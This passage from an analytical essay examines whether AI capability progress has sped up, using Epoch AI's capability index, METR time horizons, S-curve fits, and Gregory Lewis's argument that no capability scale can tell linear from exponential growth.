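Epoch AI looked for such a change by fitting two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

According to the formula, the time horizon would double about every 6.4 months at the earlier rate and every 3.5 months at the later one. METR's doubling times are about 6.5 months for the whole series and 3 months since 2024. Epoch AI also applied its method directly to METR's horizons and found a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024.

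The evidence for a change is fairly strong, but its size and date are uncertain. Two lines fitted better than one in 80 to 90% of 2,000 random resamples, depending on how heavily Epoch AI penalized the extra parameters. The 90% interval is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint.

Ho, Denain and colleagues found almost the same break with an earlier version of the data. But when they tested their program on artificial benchmark results in which progress never sped up, it still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations that researchers should then check in other ways.

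The method could also explain why the estimated breakpoint comes five months before the first reasoning models. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models that did not have to meet. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above the other. Extended backward, the lines cross in about February 2024. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, a method that makes the lines meet would place the change too early.

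### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Progress can also speed up without a breakpoint. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight possible curves for capability over time. In their formulas, y is a measure of capability, t is time, and the other letters are constants to be fitted.

| Curve | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
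| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a breakpoint | The pace changes at most once |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | The pace rises with a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
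| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | Capability becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write programs that learn from data. For the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line means that the horizon itself grows exponentially, while an exponential curve would mean that its growth rate also grows exponentially.

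The researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. They fitted each curve to the early part of the data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. A flexible curve can follow every chance variation in old data, which makes its predictions worse. They also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only major releases from three companies, and reached the same main conclusions each time.

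Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI can't tell whether the pace changed once or is still rising. The researchers also already knew about reasoning models when they chose which curves to test, so testing on later data doesn't remove every advantage of hindsight.

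A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML V2. One possible reason is that this test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the benchmark's results into task lengths and also fits the whole period from June 2023 to February 2026 with one curve, an exponential that doubles about every five months. The human working times behind that curve are estimates by language models, not measurements.

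The three measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

### Stacked S-curves

None of Epoch AI's eight curves ever levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They first fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth is fastest and begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

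They then proposed that the horizon is the product of two S-curves:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The first curve describes the basic language model, and the second describes what reasoning adds. This is a mathematical version of Branwen's stacked sigmoids. The product of the two curves can look exponential for years if one takes over as the other slows. In their fit, the base curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

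METR considers S-curves a poor choice for these data. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to completely different estimates of the final level. METR also fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a tenfold error counts the same at any length. But Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve to the horizon itself, so an error of a few minutes counts the same for every model. Predicting two minutes for GPT-2 would be wrong by a factor of 50 but would hardly affect the fit. Their curve therefore mostly describes the models from 2024 and 2025.

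Later models are strong evidence against the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which this curve places in mid-2025. Leading models then had horizons of about 100 minutes, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in December 2025, two months before the paper, though with a very wide interval. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, is above the ceiling. The larger task set raised some horizons by as much as 55%, which is too little to explain a 12-hour result.

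The model with two S-curves is harder to reject, although it also seems to have been too low at first. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it would have reached about six hours by July 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached twice that in February. The plateau was forecast for after July, when METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models. The researchers consider both their forecast and continued exponential growth plausible, and they expect the plateau only if no new breakthrough follows reasoning.

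### Readings from the second half of 2026

The ECI doesn't have METR's 16-hour limit, so it is the better guide to recent months. Epoch AI's newest analysis uses data from 1 September 2026. From o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 13 reasoning models set new records, all within about two points of a line that rises 14 points a year. The best score rose from 136.6 to 162.5 with no clear acceleration or slowdown.

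That is more than twice the 6 points a year for other models, but the two lines mostly cover different years. Epoch AI ends the line for other models with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and counts every later model as a reasoning model. The comparison can show that progress became faster, but not how much of the change was due to reasoning.

The trend may be different for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes an investigation by METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. On an index of benchmarks that Anthropic uses, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considers that share very uncertain.

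If this is right, it is an example of the feedback that Harris and Raskin described in 2023. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered the most useful evidence from the published report. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The faster pace is clear only when the data include internal models, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). With public models alone, the data could instead be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview.

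Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends overstate progress on real work, using data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than an extension of METR's trend would predict. METR itself found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. The OpenAI data cover only four months at one company, but they show that exponential growth on well-defined tasks doesn't guarantee the same growth on other tasks.

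### Why neither series goes back further

METR's series begins in February 2019, twenty months after the transformer, and every model in it is a transformer. AlexNet and the translation networks of the time could not do its tasks, which require reading instructions and writing text or code. Extending the trend backward doesn't give a meaningful horizon for AlexNet either. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2012, AlexNet's would have been less than a thousandth of a second, which is shorter than any task takes a person.

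The ECI has the same problem, since its benchmarks are also tests for language models. Even when Epoch AI accepted models with fewer scores to extend the index, it found only two from 2019 and 2020 and decided to start in December 2021. A change of pace in 2017 would not appear in either series, because neither includes measurements from before then.

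## Whether any scale of AI capability can separate linear from exponential

The ECI rises in a fairly straight line while time horizons grow exponentially, and Gregory Lewis thinks neither shows the true shape of progress. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026), he argues that nobody has a scale on which equal distances represent equal gains in capability. If he is right, better data alone can't settle whether capability grew linearly until 2017 and exponentially afterwards.

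### What different scales can show

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Someone who dips a hand into several bowls of water can rank them from coldest to warmest but can't say how much warmer each bowl is than the one before it.

An interval scale, such as Celsius, also has equal steps. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is half as large as a rise from 100°C to 120°C, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. But ratios change between the two scales. In Celsius, the ratio of 30 to 20 is 1.5, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 86 and 68, a ratio of about 1.26. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it the warmer temperature is only about 3% higher.

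Distinguishing linear from exponential progress requires comparing one year's gain with the next, which takes at least an interval scale. If a thermometer reads 10, 11, 13 and 17°C at hourly intervals, the gains double each hour, from 1 to 2 to 4. They also double in Fahrenheit, from 1.8 to 3.6 to 7.2. An interval scale can therefore distinguish steady gains from gains that grow by a constant factor, although only a ratio scale can show that the temperature itself has doubled. An ordinal scale records only order, so the same four readings could be replaced by 1, 2, 3 and 4, which rise in a straight line.

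Changing the units of an interval scale replaces each value y with ay + b, which multiplies every gain by the same number a. An ordinal scale allows any increasing function of y, including the logarithm, which turns exponential growth into a straight line.

### Benchmark scores

Counts of correct answers have a true zero, so 20 correct answers are twice as many as 10. But people usually care about the ability behind the score. Lewis describes two links between the score and that ability. The score has to reflect what the test measures, which in turn has to match the ability people care about. Both links are strong for sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. They are much weaker for mathematics, where a student who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better than one who gets four, but not 50% better.

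The value of an extra point also depends on the use. An autopilot that fails one time in a hundred may be as useless as one that fails one time in ten, so almost all the value is in the last fraction of a percent. For a system that tries to make scientific breakthroughs, going from no successes to a few could matter more than any later improvement.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems, as an example. If a new model scores 20 percentage points higher than the last one, it has solved 60 more problems. The model may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that solves 60 similar problems. Sometimes even the better of two models is hard to identify. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, seemed to have different strengths. One solved about 40% of the problems in the three easier tiers and 20%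 of those in the hardest, while the other solved about 60% and 5%.

### Winning odds

Elo ratings come closer to a proper scale. They are logarithms of Bradley–Terry strength, which has a true zero. A player with zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent.

We can apply the same method to a benchmark by treating it as an opponent. A model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1, and one that answers a third correctly has odds of 1 to 2, so the first is twice as strong. The student with six correct answers has odds of 3 to 2 and the student with four has odds of 2 to 3, so by this method the first is 2.25 times as strong, while the ratio of their raw scores was 1.5. Both ratios come from the same test, and neither measures how much better the first student is at mathematics.

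Winning odds work well for games because being good at a game mostly means winning it. Elsewhere, they depend heavily on how small a difference between competitors the contest can detect. In an example from Lewis, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will hire Alice almost every time, so her odds of getting the job are very high. An employer who notices only differences of 50% will choose between them almost at random, even though Alice is just as productive as in the first case.

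Even in chess, the odds of winning can be a misleading measure of strength. The best programs now never lose to people, so by that measure they would be infinitely stronger. Lewis thinks they never lose partly because they avoid mistakes, which is an important part of playing well but perhaps not all of it.

### Where the ECI's equal steps come from

Epoch AI estimates the ECI by assuming that a logistic curve relates a model's capability to its benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, this assumption makes the steps from 27% to 50%, from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% each count as one unit of capability.

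Other curves can fit the scores just as well. Lewis cites a test from the paper behind the index, in which a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at both ends each accounted for about 87% of the variation. But the choice between them can change the measured size of an improvement. Going from 88% to 98% on one benchmark is nearly twice as large a gain as going from 27% to 50% if the logistic curve is used, but less than half as large if the straight line is used.

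This problem affects the long trend less, because a model that scores 98% on an easy benchmark usually scores somewhere in the middle on a harder one. Lewis accepts that the overall picture would look much the same with another curve. He also found that replacing each model's ECI with its rank hardly changes the graph, since the two correlate at about 0.97.

Rank is a bad measure of progress. Releasing one greatly improved model raises the top rank by one, while releasing the same improvement as 100 small upgrades raises it by 100. A straight line in rank could therefore reflect a steady flow of releases, so the ECI's resemblance to rank is not evidence that each point on the ECI represents the same amount of progress.

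Lewis mainly objects to Epoch AI's assumption that the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. He doubts that this holds for such different tests. If each curve can have its own shape, the scores determine only the order of the models, not how far apart they are.

Schools have a similar problem when they measure children's progress over many years. No single test suits both a six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old, so researchers join tests of increasing difficulty. The way they join the tests can make children's learning seem to speed up or slow down. A human ability test may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and a typical model has results on only a minority of the benchmarks.

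Epoch AI is more confident in its scale. Its *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other important quantities may not be linear in ECI points, such as METR's time horizon, which doubled with roughly every five points when the index was launched.

People's impressions of GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are a rough test of a capability scale. Many were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the later step was possibly twice as large when measured by the method behind the ECI. The method's developers suggested that the models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change seem smaller, or that their own data on the older models was too limited. Lewis thinks no special explanation is needed, because nothing guarantees that the scale matches what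 impresses people. He calculates that the later step was about 30 times as large as the earlier one when measured in minutes of time horizon.

### If capability were proportional to the time horizon

Unlike the ECI, time horizons have a true zero and a unit that everyone understands, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon. But a model with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as a model with a one-hour horizon.

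Lewis tests the idea that capability is proportional to the horizon by comparing two versions of Claude. He takes a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, slightly below the figure METR gave before its March correction, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If the idea were right, this 426-minute gain would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds absurd.

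He admits that the example may be a "cheap shot". Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and its horizon is very uncertain. At an 80% success rate, the upgrade is only 40% as large as all the progress before it. But the step from Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 is also larger than all the progress before it at both success rates, and it was measured better.

Every exponential trend has this property. If a quantity doubles every six months, its gain over the latest seven months is larger than all its earlier growth. Anyone who believes that capability itself grows exponentially has to accept this conclusion, whichever models we compare.

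Some researchers use the length of tasks AI can complete as a scale of its capability. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) start from METR's finding that this length doubles about every seven months. They conclude that AI systems become more than three times as capable each year and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. They project that AI will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. They warn that people underestimate exponential change because each doubling adds as much as all previous growth.

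The arithmetic is correct, since a seven-month doubling time gives about 1,200-fold growth in six years. The weak step is treating task length as capability. A 1,000-fold increase is about ten doublings, or 50 ECI points by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, which is two and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Whether the forecast sounds revolutionary or merely fast therefore depends on the scale. O'Neill and colleagues caution that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but that is a separate problem from the choice of scale.

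Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child might need a little longer than an adult to work out a multiplication, while an untrained adult might need weeks to answer an exam question that a mathematics doctoral student could finish quickly. Studies of human response times support this idea, since the times usually vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. METR also found that its own engineers completed tasks from maintaining its code about ten times as fast as contractors did.

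If this is right, steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to completing about six percentage points more of the tasks. Timing faster or slower people would scale every horizon by roughly the same factor, so the doubling time would not change much.

Lewis grants that the exponential scale could be the true one and that our impressions could compress it, as our eyes and ears compress brightness and loudness. On that scale, a child who grows up to be a mathematician must also become many thousands of times better at mathematics. An AI system could then be 100 times as capable as an average person and still fall far short of the best people, so "100 times" would be less alarming than it sounds.

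### Whether new tests produced the 2024 acceleration

The choice of scale can also create a change of pace. Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024, both on the ECI and on time horizons. Lewis argues that the speed-up may be an artefact of both measures.

The benchmarks that appeared alongside reasoning models may have shifted the ECI toward what those models do well. They also separated models more sharply, with estimated slopes on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of pre-2024 benchmarks, or twice as steep when Lewis removed a setting that pulls the estimates closer together.

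Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows what a steeper slope does, using two benchmarks of equal difficulty.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. WeirdML was the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, as Lewis would expect. But ARC-AGI dates from 2019, so steep slopes aren't limited to new benchmarks.

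METR's tasks may have a similar problem. The shortest quarter are single software actions from a set called SWAA, and most of the others come from a set of longer tasks called HCAST. The best models' scores began to rise faster after passing about 25%, which is where the SWAA tasks end and the HCAST tasks begin.

Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because a small gain in accuracy per action becomes a much larger gain when many actions must all go right. Constant progress could therefore seem to speed up when models move from the short tasks to the long ones. METR fits a single curve to both sets, so this difference in how sharply they separate models would also explain why counting all short tasks as successes lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon.

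### The best replies

Epoch AI's method already allows for steeper benchmarks. In the table above, a rise from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and one from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI both count as five ECI points. Steeper benchmarks alone therefore shouldn't make the index accelerate. The objection holds only if the curves also differ in shape, or if the new benchmarks have changed the kind of ability that the index measures.

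Lewis acknowledges this and a simpler explanation for the steeper slopes. Most results come from recent models with an ECI around 150. Much easier or harder benchmarks may appear to have shallower slopes only because nearly all of those models score close to the top or bottom. He didn't test whether the acceleration remains when the index uses only earlier or only later benchmarks, and he doubts the test would be decisive, because removing data can hide a real change.

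Another reply is that very different benchmarks largely agree on how models rank. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks that had enough models in common and found an average rank correlation of 0.73. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and programming, agreed at least as well as pairs from the same category. This is good evidence for a general ability that many tests share. One commenter on the post calls such agreement partial validation, and Lewis accepts that. But a rank correlation measures only how similarly two tests order the models, so a high one is compatible with any shape of progress.

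A general acceleration should appear in every field, but Epoch AI's separate indices for areas such as mathematics and software engineering can't show whether each area has improved at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales them all to the level of the general index.

Some commenters think the argument is mostly about units. One says that linear progress in ratings like Elo or the ECI is the same as exponential improvement, because the ratings are logarithms of winning odds. Another recommends taking the logarithm of time horizons because the trend then becomes a straight line. Lewis agrees that the two graphs are equivalent, but replies that the convenience of an axis isn't evidence of whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. I think he is right, and his point applies equally to people who prefer the straight line because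 it looks less alarming.

A more practical view is that a scale is justified if it predicts outcomes well. A commenter with this view points out that scientists and engineers often choose the outcomes they need to know about, then look for measurements that predict them. Even temperature leaves room for judgement, since one degree matters much more near absolute zero than on a warm day. IQ has no natural unit, but it helps predict academic achievement and job performance.

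Good predictions can show that a trend is real, but they don't always show which scale is right for it. A correct forecast that the time horizon will double from four hours to eight is also a correct forecast of the rise in its logarithm. Relating the horizon to an outcome, such as the time AI saves programmers, can help settle the choice. If each doubling of the horizon saved the same number of additional hours, the logarithm would be the right scale for predicting time saved, but if each doubling also doubled the time saved, the right scale would be the horizon itself. The right scale might differ for another outcome, such as the number of scientific discoveries.

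### Compute, working hours and money

If no test score has the right intervals, a quantity with a natural unit may be a better choice. Lewis thinks money is the least bad option. The amount customers will pay for an upgraded model measures how much the upgrade is worth to them, though not the model's capability. Economic measures also matter in their own right. Most people know why they should care if unemployment doubles, but an ECI of 300 has no obvious meaning.

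Money is also a flawed measure of AI capability. AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is still hard to see. One commenter calculates that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years, so the trend has to break before then.

Sales are a particularly poor measure of progress before 2017. Much of deep learning's early value came from improving existing products such as search and speech recognition, so it didn't appear as separate AI revenue. A revenue series that starts near zero and rises steeply after 2020 would mostly reflect when companies began to sell language models.

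Hours of human work are closer to what AI systems do. A time horizon doesn't measure hours saved, because a model that can complete an eight-hour task can't necessarily do a full day's work. Researchers can measure hours saved more directly by comparing people who work with and without AI. According to Lewis, METR first found that AI slowed programmers by about 20% and later found that it sped them up by about 20%, with many caveats. Time horizons grew from about one hour to five over the same period, so the two measures were far from proportional.

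Researchers could extend this unit back to 2012 by running old systems again. For example, they could time people correcting transcripts from speech recognizers built in 2012, 2017 and 2022. But a natural unit might not settle the shape of progress, because two measures can both have a true zero and a clear meaning yet show different shapes. Suppose the human work needed for one recording falls from four hours to two hours, then one hour, then half an hour. The total hours saved per recording are 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, which looks like a slowdown. The number of recordings a person can finish in an eight-hour day is 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is exponential growth.

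The compute needed to reach a fixed score avoids some of this difficulty because it is measured in operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability, so the requirement halves about every 4.6 months. Earlier studies found halving times of 16 months for image recognition from 2012 to 2019 and about 8 months for language models from 2012 to 2023. Because these figures come from different tasks and methods, the shorter halving times may not reflect an acceleration. The 4.6-month figure also relies on the capability estimates behind the ECI.

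Even an accurate figure would measure how little compute developers need to reach a given level of capability, not how capable the best systems are. As Lewis points out, a model that needs a tenth of the compute to match another isn't ten times as capable when both use the same amount. A fixed target also becomes less informative over time. Matching AlexNet is now easy, and doing it with even less compute is no evidence of progress in writing programs. Researchers could move to harder targets and multiply together the compute reductions measured on each, but the total would depend on which targets they chose, since the transformer's advantage seems to grow with scale.

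| Measure | True zero? | Can it cover 2012 to 2017 as well as later years? |
|---|---|---|
| Winning odds in games | Yes | Yes, but only for games |
| ECI | No | No, because its benchmarks are for language models |
| Time horizon | Yes | No, because the early systems couldn't attempt the tasks |
| Money | Yes | Poorly, because much of the early value was inside other products |
| Hours of human work | Yes | Possibly, for jobs such as transcription that old systems could do |
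| Compute for equal performance | Yes | Yes, for image recognition and predicting text |

Outside games, compute for equal performance has the best data of these measures from both before and after 2017. Its main weakness for testing the 2017 claim is that each series follows only one old task, so it leaves out the new abilities that made people think progress had changed. Without a scale, many people would probably still judge the change from 2017 to 2023 to be larger than that from 2012 to 2017. But both changes were large, and Lewis thinks people struggle to say which of two large leaps is bigger. This comparison is especially hard because it is between better image recognition and the ability to write essays and programs. Even if the later change was larger, either exponential growth or a steeper straight line could explain it.
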